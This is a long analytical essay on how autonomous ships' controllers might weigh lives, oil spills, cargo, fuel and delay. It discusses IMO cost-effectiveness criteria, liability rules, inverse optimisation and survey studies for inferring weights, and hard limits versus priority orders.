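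A steering system might cost $6 million for a fleet, prevent half a death on average and save $3 million in repairs. Its gross cost is $12 million per death prevented, which fails a threshold of $8.7 million. Subtracting the repair savings gives a net cost of $6 million per death prevented, which passes. Germany and IACS recommend looking at the gross cost first, because a measure that passes on gross cost doesn't need the net figure, which adds another source of uncertainty.

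The net cost per death prevented is also misleading when a measure's savings exceed its cost. A measure that costs $2 million and saves $3 million has a net cost of –$10 million per death if it prevents a tenth of a death, but only –$1 million if it prevents a whole one, so preventing more deaths makes it look worse. For such cases, Spouge and Skjong suggest adding up all costs and benefits in money, including the value of the lives saved, and recommending the measure if this net present value is positive.

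A controller's cost function resembles net present value, since it adds everything together and the controller picks the best total. It so avoids the problem with negative numbers, but Spouge and Skjong point out that net present value hides the valuation of deaths in the sum, and a cost function does the same. An inspector who sees only the total can't tell whether a ship turned to protect people or to save its own hull, so the software would have to record each term separately.

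### What a spill costs

For oil, the IMO's guidelines give a function that engineers fitted to the costs of past spills. In the 2018 edition it is

cost = 67,275 × V^0.5893

where *V* is the number of tonnes spilled and the cost is in 2009 dollars. A second version, fitted only to spills of more than 0.1 tonnes, is 42,301 × V^0.7233.

| Size of spill | All spills | Spills above 0.1 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
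| 10 tonnes | $261,000 ($26,100 per tonne) | $224,000 ($22,400 per tonne) |
| 1,000 tonnes | $3.94 million ($3,940 per tonne) | $6.26 million ($6,260 per tonne) |

In today's dollars, these figures would be roughly 50% higher. The exponents are below 1, so the cost per tonne falls as the spill grows. This makes some sense for clean-up, because sending out boats and crews costs a lot even for a small slick. But the low exponents also mean that a hundred spills of 10 tonnes cost $26 million, while one spill of 1,000 tonnes costs less than $4 million. People in a fishing village that a single large spill could ruin would consider the 1,000-tonne spill worse.

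An engineer must apply the function to the size of each possible spill before averaging. In Motrøen and Wentworth's example, a tanker under power runs aground once in 1,348 years and spills 45,787 tonnes, an average of 34 tonnes a year. The function gives a cost of $37.5 million for the large spill, or about $28,000 a year. Applying it to the average, as if the tanker spilled 34 tonnes every year, gives about $537,000 a year, nineteen times as much.

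The function probably puts the cost of large spills far too low. The Exxon Valdez spilled about 37,000 tonnes in Alaska in 1989, and Exxon spent some $2 billion on the clean-up. For a spill of that size, the two versions of the function give $33 million and $85 million. Alaska was an extreme case, but a ship's controller needs to get extreme cases right because they make up much of the expected harm.

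*Risk acceptance criterion for tanker oil spill risk reduction measures* (Psarros, Skjong and Vanem, 2011) models spill costs with a log-normal distribution, in which most values are modest and a few are enormous. If nine spills cost $1 million each and the tenth costs $50 million, the typical cost is $1 million but the average is $5.9 million. A curve fitted to the logarithms of such costs lies near the typical value, but a controller that minimises expected cost needs the average. The paper uses its model to update a different criterion, the cost of averting a tonne of oil spilt. A single price per tonne is easy to use, but it assumes that the thousandth tonne does as much harm as the first.

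The guidelines allow analysts to multiply the function's result by two factors. One accounts for how much more society would pay to prevent a spill than to deal with it, and the other for gaps in the data. An analyst who sets both to 1 in effect assumes that a spill does no harm beyond its recorded cost. Germany and IACS proposed adding a list of databases for analysts to use, but no new coefficients.

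Neither version of the function accounts for where oil is spilled. Both assign the same cost to a tonne of heavy fuel oil in a seabird colony in May and a tonne of light diesel in a dock. A designer could account for location with a sensitivity map, such as the Norwegian one that Motrøen and Wentworth reproduce, which ranks stretches of coast by conservation value, vulnerability to oil and whether money could compensate for the damage. The map only ranks the coast in four priority classes, so someone would still have to decide how many times worse a spill is in the top class than in the bottom one.

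### Hull, cargo, fuel and hours

The remaining items have market prices, although not always a single one.

The cost of damage to the ship is the repair bill plus the earnings lost while it is in dock, or the ship's market value if it sinks. Cargo has a value on its invoice, and its owner has usually insured it for a stated sum. Fuel is the easiest to price. A ship that burns 20 tonnes a day at $600 a tonne uses $500 of fuel an hour.

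To price delay, analysts usually start with the rate at which owners hire out similar ships. At $24,000 a day, an hour's delay costs $1,000. Delay also costs cargo owners money, because their capital is tied up for longer. At an annual interest rate of 7.3%, delaying a $50 million cargo costs $10,000 a day. An analyst has to avoid counting the same loss twice, since the hire that a charterer pays for a late ship is income for its owner.

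A constant price per hour of delay is also a simplification. Losing an hour in mid-ocean may cost nothing if the berth isn't free until the evening. A ten-minute delay can grow to half a day if it makes the ship miss the tide. Fresh fish also loses value faster on the last day than on the first. A good cost function would therefore be based on the expected arrival time instead of every minute lost on the way.

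Burning fuel also has a cost to others. Each tonne releases about 3.1 tonnes of carbon dioxide. If each tonne of carbon dioxide does $200 of damage, which is within the range economists use, the true cost of the fuel is about double its price. A controller that prices oil spills but not exhaust gases will take long detours too often.

### What prices leave out

Prices come from things people buy, insure or sue over, and anything else tends to be priced at zero. Germany and IACS list avoided environmental damage, clean-up and losses to tourism and fisheries among the benefits an assessment may include, so FSA is broader in principle than an owner's accounts. In practice, the data come from clean-up bills and compensation claims.

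Records of oil spill claims include a dead guillemot only if somebody paid to wash it or to restore its colony. A fishing company can claim for lost catches, but a family that fishes for its own food may struggle to prove its loss because it has no sales records. If a fish stock takes twenty years to recover, most of the loss comes long after the last claim.

Irreversible losses are even harder to price, because environmental damage is usually measured by the cost of repair, and there is no such cost when repair is impossible. An analyst who counted only what people spent would find that a seabird colony beyond saving cost less than one that volunteers restored. Economists can instead ask people how much they would pay to keep the colony. This gives a value above zero, but respondents may not have had a settled opinion about the colony's value before they were asked.

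### Who pays after a grounding

The owner's hull insurance covers most of the damage to the ship. Most owners also belong to a mutual insurer called a protection and indemnity (P&I) club, which pays for pollution, injuries and damage to other people's property. The owner pays the deductible and perhaps a higher premium later.

Cargo owners often can't recover their losses from the shipowner. The Hague-Visby Rules excuse a carrier from liability for the "act, neglect, or default" of the master or crew in navigating the ship. It's an open question whether this covers a software error. A cargo owner might argue that a ship whose software had badly chosen weights was unseaworthy from the start, which can make the carrier liable. Cargo insurance usually pays in the meantime, and general average may spread some of the costs of saving the ship and cargo among their owners.

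For most other claims, shipowners can limit their liability. An international convention bases the limit on the ship's size. For a cargo ship of 10,000 gross tonnes, the limit is about $9 million for property claims, with a separate, higher limit for deaths and injuries. Owners lose this protection only if they personally caused the loss, either on purpose or recklessly and knowing that it would probably happen. An owner who asks for a low danger weight is probably still protected, because a loss that happens once in 50,000 voyages is not one that "would probably result".

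Liability for oil pollution is strict in most countries, but it is limited. For fuel spilled from an ordinary cargo ship, the general limit usually applies. Tankers have their own convention, which limits liability to about $46 million for a tanker of 50,000 gross tonnes. An international fund raises the available compensation to about $284 million, and a supplementary fund raises it to about $1 billion in the countries that have joined it. Companies that receive oil by sea finance these funds, although shipowners reimburse part of the money under voluntary agreements.

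The funds help victims a great deal, but they give shipowners little reason to be careful. Once a spill exceeds the owner's liability limit, the funds or the victims bear the cost of any further damage.

### One shortcut and three totals

An owner who wants the lowest expected cost would give the controller this formula:

owner's cost = chance of accident × (own loss + liability up to the limit)

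To minimise harm to everyone, the formula would have to be

total cost = chance of accident × (own loss + cargo loss + all harm to others)

Both formulas use the same chance of an accident, so they differ only in whose losses they include. The owner's formula leaves out cargo losses the owner doesn't have to pay for, harm nobody can claim for, and any losses above the limit.

Suppose a ship can take a shortcut past some shoals. The longer route costs $6,000 more, for instance because it takes four extra hours at $1,000 an hour for time and $500 an hour for fuel. The shortcut adds a one in 50,000 chance of grounding. A grounding would cost the owner $10 million and the cargo owners $20 million, and would do $400 million of harm to the coast and sea.

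| Whose losses count | Loss per grounding | Expected loss | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | $10 million | $200 | Shortcut |
| Owner and cargo | $30 million | $600 | Shortcut |
| Everyone | $430 million | $8,600 | Long route |

Taking the shortcut is the wrong choice only when the total includes everyone's losses. The owner's total is so far below $6,000 that the chance of grounding would have to be thirty times higher to change the owner's decision, and no reasonable error in the probability is that large.

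Liability narrows this gap only slightly. With a limit of $9 million for harm to the coast, the owner's loss per grounding rises to $19 million and the expected loss to $380. The expected loss would still be $380 if the damage to the coast were $800 million. Insurance can lower it to $10 if the owner bears only a $500,000 deductible. An insurer could reverse this by charging more for ships with riskier settings, and a controller's weights are easier to inspect than a master's habits. But the insurer would also leave out coastal damage above the liability limit, because it would not have to pay for it.

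Unlimited strict liability would make the owner responsible for $410 million, or $8,200 per shortcut, and the long route would then be cheaper for the owner. But many shipping companies own a single ship and couldn't pay that much. Compulsory insurance partly solves this problem, and one argument for limiting liability is that it keeps the risk insurable.

Counting everyone's losses doesn't always favour caution. If the chance of grounding were one in 100,000, the expected loss would be $4,300 and the shortcut would be better even for society. The carbon dioxide from the extra four hours adds about $2,000 to the cost of the long route, which brings it to $8,000 and almost cancels that route's advantage. These margins are much smaller than the errors in current risk models.

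The ship's choice can also depend on where the prices come from. If the grounding spills 20,000 tonnes, the IMO's function gives a cost of $23 million or $55 million, depending on the version. The total expected loss is then about $1,100 or $1,700, and the ship takes the shortcut. A designer could therefore follow the official guidelines, count every party's losses and still get the same result as counting only the owner's.

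### Objections to putting prices on life and nature

Many people object to any price on a life because they think it treats people as goods to be used up for a fee. The distinction between statistical and identified lives partly answers this objection. Everyone accepts small risks to save time or money, and nobody thinks that a person who drives to work has sold their life. But people usually take those risks for their own benefit, and the IMO's calculation also assumes that the people who pay for safety are the ones who live longer. In the shortcut example, the owner saves $6,000 and the villagers bear the risk. A price that is fair when people trade their own money against their own safety may not be fair when one party saves the money and another faces the danger. Motrøen and Wentworth say that a cost-benefit assessment should show who bears the costs and who benefits. That at least makes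 the problem visible, but a controller that acts on a single total doesn't show how costs and benefits are divided.

Measuring harm in money also gives more weight to the losses of richer people. An oil spill at a yacht harbour causes larger dollar losses than one at a poor fishing village, so a ship that minimises dollar losses will pass closer to the village. A designer could use the same values for every coast, as the IMO does for lives, or give extra weight to losses that people can't afford.

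The main objection to pricing nature is that a price implies a substitute. If a seabird colony is priced at $5 million, then saving $5 million of fuel makes up for losing it. Someone who thinks the colony has value regardless of what people would pay for it will reject that conclusion however high the price, so raising the price makes the ship more careful without answering the objection.

The usual reply is that every fixed weight implies a price, even if the designer never thought about money. Suppose a controller will delay the ship by up to two minutes to reduce a proximity cost by 0.1. At $1,500 an hour, that delay costs $50. If the reduction lowers the chance of one death by one in 100,000, the weight implies a value of $5 million for preventing a death. A weight a quarter as large would imply $1.25 million.

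This reply is right about weights, and it's a good reason to calculate the prices they imply before a ship sails. The calculation may reveal values that no one would defend. For example, a penalty that depends only on distance probably implies a different value of life in every encounter, since the same distance can mean very different risks.

But the reply doesn't show that the official prices are correct, or that it is fair for the villagers to bear the risk. It also doesn't apply to a designer who sets a hard limit on some harms instead of trading them off, although the ship will still trade among the options the limit allows. Someone who objects to $8.7 million can also use the reply to ask for a higher number. In the shortcut example, if pollution were not a factor, the ship would take the long route only if it expected a grounding to kill at least 32 people.

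## Inferring weights from surveys and from ships' behaviour

A designer who distrusts official prices can try to infer the weights from people instead, without needing a dollar value for a life or a seabird colony. The designer can ask people to choose between outcomes and work out which weights would produce their answers, or look at what crews did at sea and work out what they must have been minimising.

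### Running the cost function backwards

A controller starts with weights and finds the cheapest manoeuvre. Inverse optimisation starts with the manoeuvre and looks for weights that would have made it the cheapest. The analyst goes through four steps:

1. Write down a cost function whose weights are unknown.
2. For each recorded decision, list the options the crew had.
3. Try a set of weights and calculate how much more the crew's choice cost than the cheapest option. This difference, the gap, is zero if the crew picked the cheapest one.
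4. Add up the gaps over all decisions, and adjust the weights until the total is as small as possible.

In the earlier example, a ship can hold its course, make a small turn or make a large one. With a weight of 1 on delay, the small turn has the lowest total penalty when the proximity weight is between about 0.67 and 1.33. A master who makes the small turn therefore reveals a proximity weight in that range, and other encounters would narrow it down.

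Real crews are less consistent. Suppose one master holds course in this encounter and another makes the large turn. No single weight makes both choices optimal. The total gap between the chosen and best options is smallest at a weight of 0.67, where holding course is as good as any alternative and the large turn scores 0.2 worse than the best. The method therefore produces a weight that fits the first master's choice and counts the second master's caution as a mistake.

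The method can also attribute behaviour only to the terms the analyst included in the cost function. If ships slow down near a reef because the harbour pilot boards there, and the cost function has a term for reefs but none for pilots, the method will overestimate the weight on reefs.

### Arctic speeds, whales and ice

Pant, Fernandez and Sahoo (2026), in *Inverse Control Constrained Optimization of Vessel Speed Decisions Under Environmental Risk*, applied this method to ships in the American Arctic. They used 14.3 million AIS records from 523 vessels, covering July to October of 2010 to 2019. Tugs and towing vessels supplied 70% of the records and cargo ships 14%. They studied the choice of speed, with candidate speeds from 0 to 40 knots in half-knot steps.

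Their cost function has this form:

cost of a speed = time × (deviation from baseline speed + whale weight × whale risk + ice weight × ice risk)

- The deviation term is half the square of the difference between the candidate speed and a baseline, the speed that a statistical model predicts for such a vessel in such conditions.
- Whale risk is the expected density of whale encounters multiplied by (speed + speed²). The square stands for engine noise, which grows faster than speed.
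- Ice risk is the ice concentration multiplied by speed², plus the square of any excess over a recommended safe speed for that much ice.

The researchers scaled the three terms to similar sizes, fixed the weight of the deviation term and required the whale and ice weights to add up to 1. They estimated a separate pair of weights for each type of vessel. To check how stable the weights were, they repeated the estimate 300 times on resampled data.

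| Vessel type | Whale weight | Range in 95% of repeats | Correlation of actual and predicted speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tug or towing vessel | 0.52 | 0.28–0.72 | 0.80 |
| Cargo ship | 0.23 | 0.00–0.43 | 0.89 |
| Tanker | 1.00 | 0.70–1.00 | 0.92 |
| Passenger vessel | 0.00 | 0.00–0.00 | 0.92 |
| Cruise ship | 0.06 | 0.00–1.00 | 0.88 |

Across all vessels, the correlation between actual speeds and the fitted model's optimal speeds was 0.81, so the model accounts for about two thirds of the variation. But two sets of speeds can be closely correlated and still differ widely. Cruise ships averaged 10.6 knots and their predicted optimal speed averaged 4.5, so a controller using the weights inferred for cruise ships would travel at less than half their actual speed.

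Read literally, the table implies that tanker crews slow down for whales and hardly care about ice, while crews of passenger vessels do the reverse, which is hard to believe. Pant and colleagues explain the pattern by where the vessels sail: tankers are often in the same waters as whales, and passenger vessels rarely are. If so, the weights partly describe routes instead of priorities. The method even produced a whale weight of 0.97, with a range from 0 to 1 in the repeats, for ships that reported being aground, though the crew of a grounded ship can't be choosing its speed to spare whales.

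The weights also depend on an assumption about noise. When the researchers replaced speed² in the whale term with plain speed, nearly all the weight went to whales, and when they used speed³, nearly all of it went to ice. They chose speed² because it fitted best and gave the most plausible trade-offs.

### How much the baseline decides

In all such studies, crews act under commercial pressure, out of habit and sometimes by mistake, so their behaviour does not necessarily show a designer what a ship should do. The Arctic study's cost function has this problem because of its baseline speed.

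The baseline comes from a statistical model fitted to ships' speeds in other years. If charterers pushed those ships to hurry, the baseline is a hurried speed, and the cost function penalises a more careful ship for departing from it. The model also uses ice as an input, so the baseline already includes crews' usual response to ice, and the ice weight can capture only any remaining response.

Whale risk and ice risk both rise with speed, so the baseline is the only part of the formula that favours moving at all. It stands in for the schedule, fuel costs and the owner's other interests. Pant and colleagues acknowledge that the model may omit economic incentives. They fixed the weight of the deviation term and made the whale and ice weights add up to 1, which they would do even for a crew that ignored both risks. The study therefore can't estimate how much speed crews give up for safety or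 wildlife.

The baseline also makes the predictions look better than they are. The researchers set it to zero for a stopped ship, so all three terms are lowest at zero speed and the model predicts a stopped ship correctly whatever the weights are. The median speed in the data was zero, so stopped ships probably make up about half the records or more. The researchers don't report how well the baseline alone would have predicted speeds, but the predictions seem to depend mostly on it. When they doubled the whale weight and rescaled the whale and ice weights to add up to 1, average speeds changed by less than 0.1 knots for every type of vessel. Cargo ships sped up slightly, because the extra weight on whales came out of the weight on ice.

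A study that replaced the baseline with a term for the cost of time, and did not require the weights to add up to a fixed total, would come closer to what a designer needs, but the objection would still apply. In the earlier example of a shortcut past some shoals, the ship saves $6,000 by accepting a one in 50,000 chance of grounding. A master who takes the shortcut appears to value a grounding at less than $300 million, although the total loss would be $430 million. Applied to thousands of such voyages, the method would produce a weight that leaves out part of the harm to the coast, and a controller using that weight would keep taking the shortcut.

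The master may also care about the coast but be wrong about the odds. If the master believes the chance is one in 500,000, the expected loss is only $860 even with all the harm included, and the shortcut looks worthwhile. An analyst who applies inverse optimisation with the true chance would mistake this false belief for indifference to the coast, and the records of a voyage aren't enough to tell the two apart.

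### Rewards that predict well and steer badly

Vaidheeswaran, Jayakody and colleagues (2026), in *Does Latent Context Help?*, studied whole routes from 3,186 voyages by 202 cargo ships and tankers in the Canadian Arctic. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward that a series of actions seems to maximize. They fitted a simple reward, a weighted sum like most cost functions, and a more flexible one based on a neural network.

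The flexible reward was better at predicting a ship's next move, but the complete routes computed from it were 12 to 14 times too long. The simple reward produced routes along the right corridors, but when the researchers trained new software to maximise it, the software learned to loiter in high-reward areas. The share of simulated voyages that reached their destination peaked at 38.5% and then fell to 17.5%. Presumably the records contain too few examples of senseless voyages for either reward to rule them out. A designer therefore has to test inferred weights by letting a controller act on them in simulation.

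The team also checked whether individual ships had hidden preferences. Ships differed in speed, but most of the difference disappeared when the team compared voyages on the same route, and giving each ship its own hidden variable made the predictions worse. This supports the suspicion that the tankers' apparent concern for whales comes from their routes.

Copying crews makes more sense where everyone agrees on what a good result is. *Learning Autonomous Docking Operation of Fully Actuated Autonomous Surface Vessel* (2024) uses the same family of methods to learn docking from expert data. In docking, the expert's skill is what is worth copying, and the owner's interests conflict little with anyone else's.

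### How a discrete choice model works

A survey avoids some of these problems, because the researcher decides which options people see and can tell them the odds. Respondents also have no charterer on the phone. The usual tool for turning their answers into weights is a discrete choice model. It gives each option a score, which is the sum of its attributes multiplied by their weights, and assumes that people usually but not always choose the option with the higher score:

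chance of choosing A = e^(score A) / (e^(score A) + e^(score B))

Suppose plan A makes a ship three hours late, while plan B is on time but causes two extra oil spills per 10,000 voyages. If each hour of delay has a weight of –0.2 and each extra spill per 10,000 voyages has a weight of –0.6, plan A scores –0.6 and plan B –1.2, and the formula predicts that 65% of people choose plan A. In a real study, the analyst knows the percentages but not the weights, so a computer searches for the weights that make the recorded answers most likely. In this example, the weight for a spill is three times the weight for an hour, so respondents would accept three hours of delay to avoid one spill per 10,000 voyages.

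This is the trade-off rate a cost function needs, but the survey answers are hypothetical, and respondents lose nothing by choosing to make somebody else's ship late.

### An ethical goal function for cars

Gros, Kester and colleagues (2025), in *Modelling societal preferences for automated vehicle behaviour with ethical goal functions*, used such a model for self-driving cars. They recruited 89 people on a Dutch university campus, mostly students under 25, and dropped two who failed the attention checks. Each person saw 24 written scenarios and chose between two actions by the car, or neither. The actions differed in six attributes, each with four levels:

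- physical harm
- psychological harm
- moral responsibility, meaning how far the victim had caused the danger
- "fair innings", meaning how much of a normal lifespan the victim had already had
- the legality of the car's action
- environmental harm

The resulting function works in two stages. If one action risks death or severe injury and the other at most a minor injury, the car takes the less harmful one, whatever the other attributes are. The function uses the weights only to choose between actions in the same category. The researchers expected people to avoid severe harm above all else, so they never mixed the two categories in one question. The survey therefore can't be used to estimate how much environmental damage would be as bad as a death, and a ship's controller that relied on weights would need that estimate.

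Oddly, in the life-threatening scenarios, going from a legal action to a severe violation lowered an option's score by 1.87, while going from severe injury to death lowered it by only 1.15. Yet every participant said that physical harm should always count, and 21% said that legality never should. Many of the estimated weights were too strongly correlated to separate reliably, and the researchers removed or merged several before testing the model's predictions.

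In those tests the model predicted 63.8% of the choices correctly, compared with 50% for guessing. Gros and colleagues regard this as good for a deliberately simple first attempt. Still, the model mispredicted more than a third of the choices of the people it is supposed to represent, partly because they disagreed with one another. Their agreement was 0.29 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is full agreement. Researchers normally want at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions. A larger sample would make the average more precise but would not reduce the disagreement.

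### Experts and seafarers disagree too

Asking experts doesn't remove the disagreement. For *All things equal* (2025), Milford, Malgir and colleagues interviewed 46 people who design, deploy or regulate self-driving cars about crashes in which somebody must die. After each answer, the interviewers changed a detail, such as the number or age of the victims, to see whether the expert would change their answer.

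Seventeen experts appealed to the number of lives saved, ten to obeying the rules of the road and ten to who was responsible for the risk. Five would have considered whether the victims were good people. Three insisted on protecting the car's occupants whatever the details. Thirteen never changed their minds, and eight changed them in both scenarios. The researchers found "very little observable homogeneity". They also note that each expert got different follow-up questions, so the interviews can't be used to rank one principle above another, let alone to infer weights.

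Eight of the experts held that the people in a car have accepted the risk of travelling and may not pass it on to a pedestrian. On that view, a shipowner who saves money by passing close to the shoals has a weak claim against the people who live nearby. People's answers also depend on which group they expect to be in. Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World* describes studies of nearly 2,000 people in which respondents thought a car should value occupants and pedestrians equally, but would rather buy one that put the occupants first.

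There is very little research of this kind on ships. In *Challenges and Solutions to COLREGs on MASS Ethical Issues* (2024), L. He sent a questionnaire to 31 masters, mates, pilots, maritime lawyers and officials. It described a ship in a narrow channel that meets small vessels ignoring the rules. In the extreme case, the ship must either run aground or hit one of them.

Almost all of the ten junior officers said they would rather run aground. Some masters agreed, because human life came first. Two masters of bulk or container ships would have slowed down as much as possible and accepted the collision. A group of five tanker masters answered that a fully loaded supertanker would ram whatever was in its way, since it can hardly stop or turn and might spill its oil if it grounded. One master, who is also a maritime lawyer, called the question a test "of human nature". Four of the five chief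 mates didn't reply.

The sample is tiny and the questionnaire gives no probabilities for the outcomes, so nobody could calculate weights from it. The answers do suggest that experienced seafarers rank life and pollution differently depending on what their own ship carries.

The large surveys of seafarers are about trust. *1,009 Ship Officers Explain Why They Do Not Trust Autonomous Vessels* (2026) lists the officers' main worries as the handling of emergencies and the loss of skills and human judgement. More than 8,000 Norwegian bridge officers took part in a 2023 survey on a similar subject, according to Norwegian SciTech News. There seems to be no survey that asks the general public how a ship should rank lives, the sea, cargo and delay.

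### What would not carry over from cars

Survey results for cars do not fill this gap well because they leave out much of what a ship has to weigh. Gros and colleagues initially included delay and damage to the vehicle in their list of attributes, but dropped both because earlier participants had found them less relevant. That is reasonable for a car, which may arrive only a minute late, but delay and damage are most of what a shipowner has at stake. The initial list also did not include cargo.

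The car survey includes environmental harm, but its four levels suit a road accident. A ship can spill thousands of tonnes of oil and close a fishery for years. Even if respondents considered the worst environmental harm from a car crash unimportant, we could infer almost nothing about how they would weigh such a spill.

Ships also usually have more time than cars. The scenarios for cars describe an instant choice between two certain outcomes. On a ship, the choice of passage comes hours before any danger, and even a close encounter often lasts several minutes, so the controller can slow down, call the other vessel or alert a human. It mostly has to weigh small probabilities. The Conversation's *What do we want driverless cars to do in unavoidable fatal crashes?* criticises surveys about cars for leaving out uncertainty, and the omission matters even more at sea. A survey about ships would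 have to ask about chances such as one in 50,000, which people find hard to tell apart from one in 500,000.

Finally, the people a ship endangers often live in another country. Gros and colleagues suggest repeating their survey in each country, so that cars follow local values. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) collected 40 million decisions about self-driving cars from 233 countries and territories and found that preferences vary between cultures. A ship may have an owner in one country, a flag from a second and a crew from a third, and pass the coast of a fourth. It could adopt the values of each coast it passes, but the high seas have no local population to survey. Two ships following different surveys might also react to each other as badly as the simulated ships with different safety domains did.

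### What averaging does to minorities

The controller needs one number for each weight, no matter whose answers the analyst uses. In the earlier choice between the shoals and the deep passage, the ship takes the deep passage if the danger weight is above 37.5. Suppose 900 people in a port want a weight of 20, and 100 people in fishing villages beside the shoals want 120. The average is 30, which nobody asked for, so the ship goes past the shoals. Because the same weight applies to every voyage, the villagers never get the route they want, even though they make up a tenth of the population.

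A discrete choice model that pools everyone's answers has a similar effect. Analysts can look for groups with different values and estimate weights for each, as Gros and colleagues propose for future work, but someone must then choose between the groups. Analysts could also give more influence to the people who bear the risk. If each villager's answer counted three times, the average would be 45 and the ship would take the deep passage, but the data can't show whether three is the right number. The Conversation argues that the answer to moral disagreement is democratic participation, in which people have to take their vote seriously, and that adding up preferences is no substitute.

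Data on ships' behaviour exclude the villagers altogether, because villagers don't choose any ship's speed. Averaging also lets people discount harm to others. In the Dutch survey, 23% of participants said that a car should never take environmental harm into account. If such answers lower the weight on pollution at sea, the loss falls mainly on animals and people who live off fishing.

Animals and people not yet born can't answer a survey. The answers would reflect what respondents know and like, so whales would probably get a high weight and the plankton they eat almost none. A whale weight inferred from ship tracks measures how much crews slow down for whales, which may have little to do with how much harm the ships do to them. The passenger vessels in the Arctic study got a whale weight of almost zero, apparently because they seldom came near any. If a designer used that weight for a ferry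 that crosses whale habitat, the ferry would hardly slow down for whales.

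## Hard limits and priority orders in place of weights

The fishing villages that lose out under an average weight could ask for a limit instead of a higher weight, so that ships never take the passage past the shoals when the danger exceeds a certain level, however many hours it would save. The underlying dispute is whether a large enough saving of time or money can ever justify more danger to life or the sea.

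### Whether savings can justify danger

People who prefer weights to hard limits point out that every voyage carries some chance of a death, so anyone who lets ships sail already accepts some danger for the sake of cargo. It seems arbitrary to accept a one-in-ten-million chance of a death for a shipload of grain but refuse a one-in-a-million chance however large the benefit.

They can also argue that limits lead to avoidable deaths. A limit might force one ship to take a $100,000 detour that lowers the chance of a death by one in 100,000, while another ship, already within its limit, skips a $1,000 detour that would lower it by the same amount. If the owners gave up the first detour and paid for fifty like the second, they would spend half as much and prevent fifty times as many deaths.

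The case for hard limits is that a weighted sum can justify almost any danger to a few people if enough others gain a little. At $8.7 million for each death prevented, saving nine million customers one dollar each outweighs the death of one villager, although no single customer has anything comparable to a life at stake. A hard limit stops small gains from adding up like this. It also holds if an owner exaggerates the cost of delay, whereas a weighted sum would then favour a route closer to the shoals.

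The argument from lives saved is convincing when the same people face all the risks, or when the risks are small and widely spread. It is much weaker when one village faces most of the danger and gets none of the savings. But supporters of limits can't avoid trade-offs, because somebody has to choose between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 as the limit, and will probably consider what the stricter one would cost. People still disagree about whether the limit should hold when exceeding it would bring an unusually large saving. The regulators' approach of forbidding serious risks and weighing moderate ones against the cost of reducing them seems a reasonable compromise.

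### How a controller applies a limit

The simplest method is to discard every option that breaks a hard limit and pick the best of the rest. *A Bayesian Approach to Supervisory Risk Control of AUVs* (Bremnes, Thieme and colleagues, 2020) describes a controller of this kind for a robotic submarine that maps the underside of sea ice. A Bayesian belief network estimates the current risk. The controller considers only behaviours whose predicted risk stays within the limit and picks the one with the highest value for the mission. The researchers tested it in simulation.

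The figures below are invented, but they show how such a limit works. The limit on risk is 2%.

| Distance from the ice | Value of the data | Risk with good sensor readings | Risk with poor sensor readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 metres | 10 | 4% | 8% |
| 10 metres | 7 | 1.5% | 3% |
| 20 metres | 3 | 0.5% | 1% |

The vehicle keeps 10 metres away when its readings are good and backs off to 20 when they are poor. It wouldn't go to 5 metres even if the data there were worth 1,000. Since nobody is aboard, this limit mainly protects the owner from losing an expensive machine. A merchant ship could use the same method to protect other people.

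The limit is only as reliable as the risk estimate. Nadales, Hakobyan and colleagues (2023) address this problem in *Risk-Aware Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Control of Vessels in Natural Waterways*, which deals with tidal rivers, where shallows shift and depth readings may be wrong. Their MPC system considers every probability distribution within a chosen distance of the recorded observations and requires the limit on grounding risk to hold for the worst one. They report that the vessel avoided grounding even with few observations. The designer has to choose this distance as well as the limit, and can make the ship more cautious when data are scarce by choosing a larger distance.

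Gezer and colleagues mention two other techniques from earlier work, control barrier functions and signal temporal logic. A control barrier function measures how far the ship is from breaking a limit, and the controller restricts how fast this margin may shrink:

loss of margin per second ≤ rate × margin

If the ship must stay at least 100 metres from a shoal, it has a margin of 500 metres when it is 600 metres away. With a rate of 0.01, it may then approach at up to 5 metres per second. At 200 metres it may approach at only 1 metre per second, and at 100 metres it may not move any closer. The ship therefore slows down or turns well before it reaches the 100-metre limit, as long as it can respond quickly enough.

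A large ship responds slowly. Szłapczyński and Ghaemi (2019), in *Framework of an Evolutionary Multi-Objective Optimisation Method for Planning a Safe Trajectory*, simulated a merchant ship whose engine speed dropped from 100% to 80% of normal. The engine and propeller settled within a few tens of seconds, but the ship took several hundred. The margin must therefore account for speed and turning ability as well as distance.

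Signal temporal logic is a formal language for rules about what must happen over time, using terms such as "always", "until" and "within two minutes". A designer could write that a ship required to give way must begin a turn to starboard within two minutes and hold the new course until the other vessel is clear. The software can calculate by how much a plan satisfies or breaks a rule. For the rule "always stay more than 500 metres away", a plan with a closest approach of 620 metres scores +120, and one with a closest approach of 450 metres scores –50. Signal temporal logic suits the COLREGs better than a fixed penalty does, because many of the rules concern the order and timing of actions, but the designer still has to put numbers on phrases such as "in ample time".

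Limits can also constrain software that has no explicit rules, such as a network trained by reinforcement learning. *Modular Control Architecture for Safe Marine Navigation* (2023) combines such a network with a predictive safety filter. This type of filter simulates the effect of each command before it reaches the rudder and engine, and checks whether the ship would still have a safe way out. If not, the filter changes the command only as much as needed to keep one.

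Shallow areas have irregular shapes, so a straight line between two safe points may cross a shoal. According to *COLREGs Compliant Collision Avoidance and Grounding Prevention for Autonomous Marine Navigation* (2026), this makes it computationally demanding to build shallow areas directly, as limits, into a planner that optimises the route.

### What a limit ignores

A controller that uses danger only as a limit does not reduce it further once a plan is within that limit. The under-ice vehicle would stay 10 metres away, with a risk of 1.5% and a data value of 7, even if moving to 12 metres would cut the risk to 0.8% and lower the value only to 6.9. Szłapczyński and Ghaemi therefore call it outdated to treat collision risk only as a constraint, and argue that a ship should minimise it, especially when this takes very little extra time and fuel. A designer can both limit and minimise risk,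 as in the Kristiansund planner.

Small risks also add up across voyages. If a fleet makes 10,000 voyages, each at a risk limit of one in 10,000, the chance of at least one accident is 63%. The owner could meet a limit for each voyage by sending the cargo in more, smaller ships. Villagers would want a limit on the total danger to their coast each year, and no single ship's controller can enforce that without information about what the other ships are doing.

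### Putting one interest strictly first

A priority order, which mathematicians call a lexicographic order, compares options on one goal at a time, so it needs neither a limit nor a rate for trading one goal against another. The controller first finds the options with the lowest danger to life. If several tie, it picks those with the least pollution, and only then considers the ship, the cargo and the schedule. This seems a natural way to program the law's preference for life over commercial interests.

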